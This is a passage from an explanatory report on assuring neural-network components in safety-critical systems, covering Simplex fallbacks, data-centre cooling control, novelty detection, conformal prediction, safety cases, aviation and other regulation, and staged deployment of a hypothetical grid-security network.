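3. If the result is above zero, and the state is well inside the range for which λ is valid, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.
4. The fallback brings the voltage back towards its target.
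5. The network regains control when h ≥ mη|ḣ| and the state is again well inside its range. Here η is the control period, ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, and m is a chosen number of periods. With m = 10, h must be large enough to stay positive for another 32 milliseconds at its current rate of change.

The last step prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback stayed in control permanently. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum "dwell time" under the fallback so that the system settles before the network regains control.

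To test the switch, Damare and colleagues substituted a bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 simulated runs, the fallback took over at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three periods, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The actual network never triggered the switch in 100 ordinary runs of each microgrid layout, so the design kept the benefit of using it. On the simplest layout, the network reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback.

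The proof holds whatever the network does, even in conditions nobody foresaw, but it depends on the rest of the system. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the network must not corrupt the check or the fallback, the fallback must run in time, and the fallback must work despite the faults that engineers have planned for. The timing can be tight. In the microgrid, the network ran on a remote computer and the round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each command arrived one period late. A fallback that arrived three periods late would have used up the entire margin.

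The real system must also behave as the equations predict. The equations matched the simulator's voltages to within 0.21%, but a damaged system may differ far more. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. On a power grid, a proof that assumes every line is in service may not hold after a storm brings two down. Simplex therefore protects against unfamiliar inputs to the neural network but not against unforeseen changes in the grid.

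### Google's data-centre cooling

Google applied a similar division of labour to cooling its data centres. From 2016, neural networks recommended settings and staff applied them. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly, under operators' supervision.

Every five minutes, the controller takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use (Cooling Post). It chooses the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system verifies the actions before carrying them out. The controller has eight safety mechanisms, according to ITOps Times, and staff can take over if an action looks too risky.

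MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that energy savings under direct AI control rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Google had reported a 40% cut in cooling energy for the earlier advisory system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised that figure as irreproducible.

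*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials of a learned cooling controller in two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The controller's design could guarantee limits on its own actions, such as how low it may set the water temperature. Limits on future sensor readings, such as the air temperature in an hour's time, were much harder to guarantee because they depended on predictions. Google's advisory system also used neural networks to predict temperature and pressure an hour ahead and keep them within limits. A check that relies on predictions may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller, but a fixed limit on a setting works in any conditions.

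Newer projects report smaller savings or are still at the trial stage. Zhan and colleagues cut energy use by 14 to 21% in a working data centre in 2025, with a controller trained on recorded data. NTT Data and the cooling manufacturer Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling (Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. It also describes a controller that first learned by imitation and had its proposed actions corrected before they took effect. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that were only penalised for doing so in training.

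Cooling suits this design because a server room presumably takes minutes to overheat, which leaves far more time for a fallback than the microgrid's nine milliseconds.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In the invented grid example, the full calculation would show whether the network's verdict was right, but it takes 20 minutes and the network gives a verdict every five minutes. The operator could instead use a runtime monitor that flags unfamiliar grid states, and run the full calculation only on those.

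Dietterich describes two basic scores for how unfamiliar a new input x is. One is its distance from the nearest training example:

min d(x, xᵢ), taken over all training examples xᵢ

The other score is −log P(x), where P is a probability distribution fitted to the training data, so the score rises as the input x becomes less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Distances between raw pixels are useless for detecting novel photographs, so detectors usually compare the features that a network has learned. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Dietterich and Guyer trained one on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 and then showed it images from the other four. Most of the new images fell in the middle of the feature space, away from the known categories, but many fell among images of known categories, so a detector comparing features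 could not identify them as new. Dietterich concludes that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the evidence for detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. One of the best results comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, which detected unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. It needed the names of the unfamiliar categories, so someone had to know roughly what to expect. Detectors still do worse on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones than on obviously strange ones. In another study, 20 detection methods became less accurate overall when some of the training labels were wrong. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take.

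Hodge and colleagues also warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may raise an alarm under a black one, although the colour doesn't affect whether it will hit anything. If the grid's monitor flagged 5% of ordinary states, these false alarms would require 5,256 extra calculations a year, enough to keep one computer busy for a fifth of the time. Treating an unsafe state as safe because it looks familiar is worse, and no monitor of the inputs can prevent this when the right answer changes but the readings do not, as in the earlier maintenance outage.

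Some changes show up only across many inputs. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the training states had demand below 30 gigawatts but only 10% of this week's do, the distance is at least 0.3. If the distance is too large, the system switches to another method or alerts a person. The monitor must collect enough inputs to compare, so it reacts late to a sudden change. On one artificial dataset, two of the measures greatly overestimated a simple classifier's accuracy.

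### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives each prediction a margin of error with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the grid network predicts a number instead of a verdict, namely the highest loading that any line would reach after an outage, as a percentage of the line's limit. The method then has four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training, and run the full calculation on each.
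2. For each case, record the size of the network's error, s = |true loading − predicted loading|.
3. Choose α, the share of predictions that may fall outside their margin. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this error q.
4. Give every new prediction a margin of plus or minus q.

The true loading will then lie within the margin with probability at least 1 − α.

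Suppose the errors on nine calibration cases are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 percentage points. For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth error, 7 points. If the network predicts a loading of 90%, the range is 83 to 97%, and the monitor accepts the state as secure. If it predicts 95%, the range is 88 to 102%, which includes an overload, so the monitor sends the state to the full calculation.

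The guarantee does not depend on a theory of the network. If the nine earlier errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order, the new one has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest of the ten. This condition, called exchangeability, is slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution, but distribution shift still breaks it. If a heatwave tripled every error, only four of the nine would be 7 points or less. The monitor would still report the same margin, but that margin would cover about 44% of cases instead of the intended 80% or more.

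Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all states. If storms make up 5% of states, the margin could fail in every storm and still hold 80% of the time overall. The operator could calibrate separately on insecure states, but the earlier target allows the network to miss only about one in 10,500 of them. With α that small, k is larger than n unless there are at least 10,499 calibration cases, and the real grid would take about ten years to produce that many insecure states.

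In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. Like the repairs to demand forecasts in 2020, it needs prompt feedback, which the grid network does not get.

### How a check changes the testing burden

A check can greatly reduce the amount of testing that the network needs:

system failure rate = network's error rate × probability that the check misses an error, given that the network is wrong

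The tolerable rate in the grid example is one missed insecure state in ten years, which would take 30 failure-free years to demonstrate. If a check catches 99% of the network's misses, the network can miss ten insecure states a year and still meet that target. By the zero-failure rule, the operator can demonstrate this higher rate with about 110 days (3/10 of a year) without a miss by the network.

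But the operator now has to show that the check catches 99% of the network's errors. The same rule applies, with those errors as the trials. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, 95% confidence requires 299 errors, all of them caught. A network that makes ten errors a year would take 30 years to make that many, so waiting for them in service would save no time. The operator has to provoke the errors, for example with an adversarial search in a simulator. Two results that each have 95% confidence also guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.

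The condition "given that the network is wrong" matters most. A check that works on 99% of randomly chosen states may still miss most of the network's errors if it tends to fail on the same states as the network. In the table below, the check cannot detect some share of the errors and catches 99% of the rest.

| Errors the check cannot detect | Errors it misses in total | Errors the network may make | Failure-free testing needed |
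|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 a year | 110 days |
| 1% | 2% | 5 a year | 218 days |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 a year | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.2 a year | 15 years |

A shared blind spot covering one error in a hundred is therefore enough to double the testing required. The 299 provoked errors may not reveal the blind spot. If the network and the check both rely on a simulator that is wrong about a new model of solar panel, as in the earlier example, the check could catch all 299 errors and still miss every error the panel causes.

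The network and its check can also share features. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones. Built-in detectors take less computing, but their performance is closely tied to the model's. Network B in the earlier example learned to judge security by temperature and ignore the flow on the lines. A detector built on B's features would miss a dangerously heavy flow on an ordinary summer day, because those features would reflect only the familiar temperature.

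A check based on physics has different weaknesses from the network, but both may fail at the same time. The linear screen in Manoharan's study, for example, was unreliable under stress, when a network is also likely to be least reliable. The operator should measure how often the check misses the network's errors, separately for storms, heatwaves and unusual line outages, and use the worst figure for those conditions.

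### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without power at one point and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

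Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of a power cut that put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut also caused a surge of requests and a backlog. Some replies came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

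Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was sensible on its own, but one event caused many cars to need help at once. Stopping is also a much better fallback for one car than for a fleet. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

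Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it relies more on the learned driver in the conditions that used to trigger them. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake.

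The grid operator's fallback could fail in the same way. If the monitor flags 5% of states, it sends 0.6 an hour to the full calculation. One computer can handle three an hour, five times the average load. In a heatwave, the monitor might flag all twelve states each hour. After eight hours, the computer would have finished 24 of 96 calculations, and a newly flagged state would wait a full day for its result. Four computers could keep up, although each result would still describe the grid as it was 20 minutes earlier.

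Extra computers are cheap, but other fallbacks are harder to expand. Rueß and Burton note in *Safe AI* (2022) that traditional safety engineering ultimately relies on a responsible person. A control room cannot quadruple its staff in an hour. If several neighbouring operators plan to import power whenever their networks are in doubt, a regional heatwave could leave them all competing for the same supply.

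An operator should therefore size the fallback for the worst hour it can imagine, and rehearse that hour by flagging every state in a simulated heatwave. The operator also needs a rule for when the queue is full, such as treating every unchecked state as insecure and reducing the flow on the most heavily loaded lines. Reducing the flow requires spare generation elsewhere on the grid, which may be scarce in a heatwave.

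## The safety case and what regulators accept

The transmission operator may have error-free tests, some proofs and a monitor with a measured catch rate, but none of these alone shows that the grid is safe enough with the neural network in use. Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence plus a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

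Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. They attach every assumption to the claim that depends on it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from Paterson and colleagues, build the safety case for one learned component while they are developing it. The worked example is a car's road-sign reader.

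1. Scoping: engineers describe the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed. A sign read correctly but placed wrongly is also dangerous, because a car that obeys a sign meant for the exit lane may stop on a motorway.
2. Requirements: they translate the system's safety requirements into ones that a model can be tested against, and argue that the two are equivalent.
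3. Data: they set requirements for the training, validation and test data, which partly take the place of a written specification.
4. Learning: they justify the type of model and the way they trained it.
5. Verification: they check that the model meets its requirements on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Deployment: they check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements with the model installed.

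The stages can repeat. If verification shows that the reader fails in fog, the team may have to tighten a requirement from the second stage and then collect more foggy images.

AMLAS supplies a template argument for each stage, with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence. This saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. They also distinguish safety from performance, because the same model can be safe in one system and unsafe in another.

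### A safety case for the grid network

A short safety case for the invented grid network might make this claim: using this version of the network causes at most one blackout in 10,000 years. The context is one verdict every five minutes, temperatures up to 43 degrees and at most two lines out of service. A monitor sends unfamiliar states to the full calculation, and outside these conditions staff ignore the network and rely on the full calculation alone. The argument has five steps:

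1. A wrong "secure" verdict leads to a blackout only if a critical line then fails (1 chance in 100) and the automatic protection fails too (1 in 10). The network and monitor together may therefore let through one insecure state in ten years.
2. The network missed none of 314 insecure states drawn at random from the simulator. With 95% confidence, it would miss at most ten of the 1,051 that occur in a year.
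3. The monitor flagged all 299 errors that engineers provoked. With 95% confidence, it catches at least 99% of the network's errors.
4. The real grid behaves like the simulator and produces a similar mix of states, so both rates also apply in service.
5. Ten misses a year, of which 1% get past the monitor, make one in ten years.

Step 4 of the case assumes that the network will generalise from the simulator to the real grid. The tests measured how well it generalises to new simulator states, but no test or theorem in the argument shows that this result holds on the real grid. The other steps are measurement and arithmetic, so a reviewer with one day should spend most of it on step 4.

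The operator then lists the doubts that could defeat the argument and answers each one.

| Doubt | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is wrong about some equipment | Compare it with recordings of real disturbances | Equipment that has not yet been through a disturbance |
| Storms cause both misses and line failures | Test storm states separately, against a stricter limit | Storms worse than any simulated |
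| The monitor misses the same states as the network | Provoke errors in several different ways, and use the worst catch rate | Kinds of error that nobody provoked |
| The designers have seen the test states | Have a separate team draw them and keep them sealed | Shared habits of thought between the teams |
| A heatwave floods the full calculation with requests | Install four computers and rehearse the worst hour | A shortage of spare generation |
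| The grid changes | Suspend the case whenever new kinds of equipment connect | Changes that nobody reports |

The doubt about storms increases the evidence needed. Suppose that 50 of the year's insecure states occur in storms, and that a critical line is 20 times as likely to fail then. If the operator splits the blackout allowance equally between storms and other weather, the network may miss at most 0.5% of insecure states in each. To show this, the operator needs 598 error-free insecure states from storms and another 598 from other weather, instead of 314 in total. The operator must also show that the monitor achieves its 99% in storms.

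### Uncertainty and confirmation bias

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) examines where such arguments are weak. Engineers may be unsure of the context they have stated, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. On the grid, they might have left a condition out of the operating domain, mislabelled some test states, or trusted the simulator too much. Testing ten times as many states would make the measured miss rate more precise, but it would not add the missing condition or make the simulator more accurate.

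Burton and Herd attribute the uncertainty to the complexity of the task and its environment, as well as the complexity of the model. Some uncertainty would therefore remain even if engineers fully understood the network. They conclude that a sound safety case needs qualitative argument as well as measurements, and that its owners have to keep revising it after deployment.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, made a more basic criticism in 2011. She argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. She wanted them to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

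The usual example of a flawed safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that an aircraft type with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. A grid operator could easily make the same assumption about a neural network with no known misses, but with less justification, because most misses leave no trace.

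Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby responded to the criticism with a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires developers to search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each.

That answers Leveson's objection only if the people who look for defeaters have something to gain by finding them. The team that built the network has a deadline, so somebody else should do the search. A reviewer can also ask which of the recorded doubts changed the design or the tests, because if none did, the search was probably a formality.

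### What EASA asks about generalisation

Aviation has the most detailed rules for learned components, though most are still drafts. EASA's 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants. It lists fifteen objectives for managing the learning process, and LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. The applicant has to show that

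P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap to be tolerated and δ is the chance that the statement fails. EASA sets no value for either. It would presumably reject a vacuous bound, but the objective does not say how tight the bound must be.

The paper first refers applicants to learning theory and includes a version of the VC bound. With a VC dimension of one million and a million training examples, this bound allows a generalisation gap of up to 83 percentage points. EASA concedes that the bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", though it hopes for sharper ones. For now, it accepts bounds from a held-out test, such as the margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 cases given earlier.

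LM-04 therefore sounds like a demand for theory, but in practice an applicant can meet it by measuring performance. The neighbouring objectives ask for more:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-05 and LM-06 | Record the results of training, and assess any later change such as storing parameters less precisely |
| LM-07 and LM-08 | Choose a model neither too simple nor too flexible, and show that training is reproducible |
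| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data, pass it to the safety assessment, and explain any divergence from the figures used for LM-04 |
| LM-10 | Test the model against each of its requirements |
| LM-11 | Analyse how far the result depends on the training examples, labelling errors or random starting values |
| LM-12 | Verify that small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output anywhere in the operating domain |
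| LM-13 | Test adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to cause errors |
| LM-14 | Verify the bounds from LM-04 on the test data |
| LM-15 | Describe the final model |

Under LM-14, checking the bound against the test data proves nothing if the applicant calculated the bound from that same data. The applicant then needs a second test set that nobody has used. EASA does warn that adjusting the model after a disappointing test may spoil the test data and make a new set necessary.

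The bound also holds only for data drawn from the same distribution. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls a check that inputs fit the expected distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. An applicant who relies on LM-04 therefore also needs a runtime monitor, which has its own limits.

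*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. That seems right for LM-12, which covers the whole operating domain, but too strong for LM-04, where EASA explicitly allows testing. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they appear limited to local evaluations.

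EASA prefers test data from the real world, but it allows surrogate models, which imitate a slower calculation, to be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity simulator. This exception would matter to an applicant with something like the grid network. It makes testing much cheaper but leaves the simulator's own errors untested, which is the weakness in step 4 of the grid's safety case.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. The grid network would not be exempt, because the full calculation is too slow to check every output. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

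### Aviation rules in December 2026

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and hopes they can later support AI in other areas of aviation. Consultation was due to run until March 2026.

The proposal is a general framework. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA says that notice will link the framework to existing aviation regulations, but its September 2026 account of its work still listed only the first notice.

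In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system may initially be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further, as it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. Taken literally, that standard would exclude most neural networks regardless of their test results.

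EASA (2026) also released a third version of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June, and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. According to the unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If so, EASA would give limited weight to the argument that a new method is better than the one it replaces.

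An industry standard should set out how applicants can show what the rules require. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, has worked on it since 2019 under the name ED-324/ARP6983. Its planned publication date keeps slipping. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

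The first edition will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples, at development assurance level C or below. In principle, the standard could still apply to a learned function whose failure would destroy a small aeroplane, because the required level depends on the aircraft as well as the severity of the failure. EUROCAE notes that a catastrophic failure calls for level A in a large passenger aircraft, but may call for only level C in many light ones.

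The committee states in its slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance" at agreed thresholds. This contradicts AMLAS, whose position is stronger. The earlier comparison with the old approximation showed that meeting the thresholds amounts to safety only if they already account for where the errors fall.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the leading case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. The function is at level D and uses a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm.

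Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this sort of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement settles what Collins has to show. It also applies to a function chosen because its failure would matter little, so it is a thin precedent for anything more critical. (Cofer works for Collins.)

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA has doubts about ED-324, because the draft emphasises the development process over the model that finally flies. The FAA wants evidence about that model:

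- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain;
- its expected error, and the confidence in that figure;
- how sensitive it is to small changes of input;
- whether the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA's objection is strong. A careful process makes a good model more likely, but the same process could produce either network A or network B from the earlier heatwave example. EASA mainly worries about whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rulemaking. If the two regulators don't converge, companies may have to certify the same model twice.

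### Nuclear power, railways, grids and the AI Act

Outside aviation, no regulator discussed here asks for a generalisation bound.

| Regulator or rule | Process | Measured or estimated performance | Restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Learning assurance at every stage | Test results and bounds | Not levels A or B at first, and no learning in service |
| FAA | Existing processes, adapted case by case | Evidence about the deployed model | Low-criticality functions first |
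| Nuclear regulators | Quality assurance and, in Britain, a full safety case | Independent checks of the finished system | Scrutiny rises with consequence and autonomy |
| European railways | Risk assessment with an independent assessor | A risk estimate where no precedent exists | None specific to learned models |
| North American grid | Trained staff, and procedures for data quality | An assessment at least every 30 minutes | None specific to learned models |
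| EU AI Act | Risk management and documentation | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider must declare | Human oversight |

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI, which sort proposed uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The legal routes differ by country. An American nuclear plant can change its equipment without prior approval only if, among other conditions, the change raises the likelihood of an accident or malfunction no more than minimally. This is hard to show when nobody can state the new component's failure rate.

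Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two separate lines of argument for important software. The developer shows that it built the software well, and someone else examines the finished product independently, for instance with statistical tests. This division would suit machine learning, because the independent examination does not depend on understanding why the network works. Good development is harder to show, since many accepted practices assume code that a person can read.

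European railways assess a significant change by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the change with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A learned obstacle detector has no settled code of practice and few precedents, so its risk has to be estimated explicitly. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the reference target is one failure in a billion operating hours. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so the detector would need an independent check.

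The North American grid's reliability standards concern results more than methods, and they do not prescribe the type of model. Transmission operators must make sure someone assesses the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. They also need a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis.

An operator whose full calculation takes 20 minutes could therefore meet the 30-minute rule without the neural network, and use the network only to monitor the system between calculations. A wrong "secure" result from the network would then go undetected for about half an hour, until the next full calculation. This regime is the least strict of the group for the hypothetical network, and it leaves the operator to provide nearly all of the justification.

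The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The grid network would probably count, because its purpose is to protect the supply. Its provider would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy. For infrastructure of this kind, the provider can assess its own compliance.

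These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties mostly don't apply directly to aviation and railways, because the Act works through those sectors' own legislation. EASA is writing NPA 2025-07 for this reason.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI regulation for lacking verifiable risk thresholds, and cites DO-178, aviation's software standard, as proof that such thresholds are possible. The criticism is fair, because an operator cannot tell from the AI Act's word "appropriate" whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable. DO-178 is a less apt comparison, because regulators approve aviation software based on how it was developed, not on a measured failure rate. Copying DO-178 would make the AI Act's process requirements stricter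 but still not set an acceptable failure rate.

### The gap between two fields

The National Academies' 2025 report found a gap between machine learning and safety engineering that neither field can close alone. Machine learning researchers mostly compete for better average scores on shared test data, while safety engineers want evidence about rare, harmful failures before a system enters service. The report calls for research that combines the two fields, along with corresponding standards and training.

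LM-04 uses a concept from learning theory, but the bound that an applicant can realistically supply describes average error. The safety assessment needs the rate of one particular dangerous error in the worst part of the operating domain. EASA tells applicants to pass their test results to the safety assessment but leaves them to convert those results into that rate. Pai's calculation for the sign detector shows how much the conversion can depend on assuming that errors are independent.

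## Staged release, trust in the control room and supervision in service

Step 4 of the grid's safety case assumes that the real grid behaves like the simulator. Tests inside the simulator cannot check this assumption, but the operator can check part of it after approval by giving the neural network influence in stages and moving to the next stage only when the evidence justifies it.

### Four stages and their gates

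In shadow operation, the network runs on live data while its output has no effect. Staff then start to see its verdicts as advice. Later the network may act by itself within narrow limits, and finally within wider ones. For the invented grid network, the gates might look like this:

| Stage | What the network may do | Evidence that opens the gate | Sign that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Log verdicts that nobody in the control room sees | A finished safety case based on the simulator | Stale or missing inputs, or more errors than the simulator predicted |
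| Advice | Show its verdicts to staff | A year in shadow operation, with every verdict rechecked | Three separate misses in three months, or staff accepting planted errors |
| Limited control | Move up to 50 megawatts of generation in one region | Simulations in which the network's actions change its inputs, then a trial on randomly chosen days | More states close to a line's limit than on days without the network |
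| Wider control | Move more generation, across the whole grid | A year of limited control, and a rehearsal of the fallback at full load | Any sign above, or a change to the grid that the safety case does not cover |

When a gate closes, the network returns to the previous stage. Before each stage begins, the operator should write down the signs that would close the gate and let someone outside the project act on them. Once a network saves money every day, there will always be an argument for waiting another week before moving it back.

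Limited control is close to what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment. They want an AI system to have restricted permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to reverse its changes, and points at which a person must approve.

Four computers could run the full calculation on every live verdict, so a year in shadow operation would yield 105,120 checked verdicts. About 1,051 of these would concern insecure states, and if insecure states come in spells of an hour, there would be about 88 separate spells. If the network misses none of them, the zero-failure rule excludes only miss rates above 3.4%. The safety case allows ten misses in 1,051, or about 1%, and demonstrating a rate that low on the real grid would take 299 spells, or 3.4 years. A year of shadow operation is therefore a coarse check on step 4, though it is the most direct one available.

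Shadow operation is much better at exposing faults in the data that reach the network. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes a model for a remotely operated machine that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. Its sensor data mixed depths with elevations, and the work logs were too coarse to show when digging took place. For one cable, the log covered nearly three hours, although the machine had started many minutes into that period. A similar fault on a grid might be a substation reporting its flows with the opposite sign, which a day or two of shadow operation would probably reveal.

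### What shadow operation cannot show

In shadow operation, people and older software still control the grid. The shift Manoharan described, in which a learned controller steers the grid into new states, therefore cannot appear until the controller's output begins to affect the grid.

Suppose 2% of states in shadow operation lie close to a line's limit. The network is wrong on 5% of those and on one in 10,000 of the rest, so its overall error rate is 0.11%. The operator then lets it choose generator settings to save money. Cheap settings tend to load lines heavily, so perhaps 60% of states now lie close to a limit. The error rate rises to 3.0%, about 27 times as high, although the network's parameters have not changed.

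Searching for cheap settings makes this worse by favouring the network's mistakes. If a controller tries 100 settings and takes the cheapest one that the network classifies as secure, it has a good chance of choosing an insecure one that was misclassified, because insecure settings are often the cheapest.

The same difficulty arises with real data from the cable-burying machine. An arm guides the cable into the trench, and the model predicts harmful peaks in the load on that arm up to three minutes ahead, so that the crew can slow down. Scaramuzza and Tamburri replayed the model's recommendations against recorded work and estimated that following them would cut non-productive time by 11%. But nobody had followed them when the recordings were made. The machine's front tools sit about 15 metres ahead of the arm, so at 250 metres an hour the arm reaches the same soil 3.6 minutes after the tools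 do. If the crew took the advice and halved the speed, the delay would double to 7.2 minutes, and a model that assumed a fixed delay would use data from the wrong stretch of seabed. Only a trial in which crews act on the advice could establish whether the saving is real.

The feedback loop starts at the advice stage, before the model controls anything directly. Staff who act on its advice change the system's next state, which produces data that shadow operation could not. Regulators have begun to ask about such loops. EASA slides from November 2025 include a requirement to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

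Engineers can first study the loop in a simulator that responds to the network's actions. They can then give the network limited control on randomly chosen days and compare those days with the others. Whole days are better than hours because an action at 14:00 still affects the grid at 15:00.

### Reliance that should match reliability

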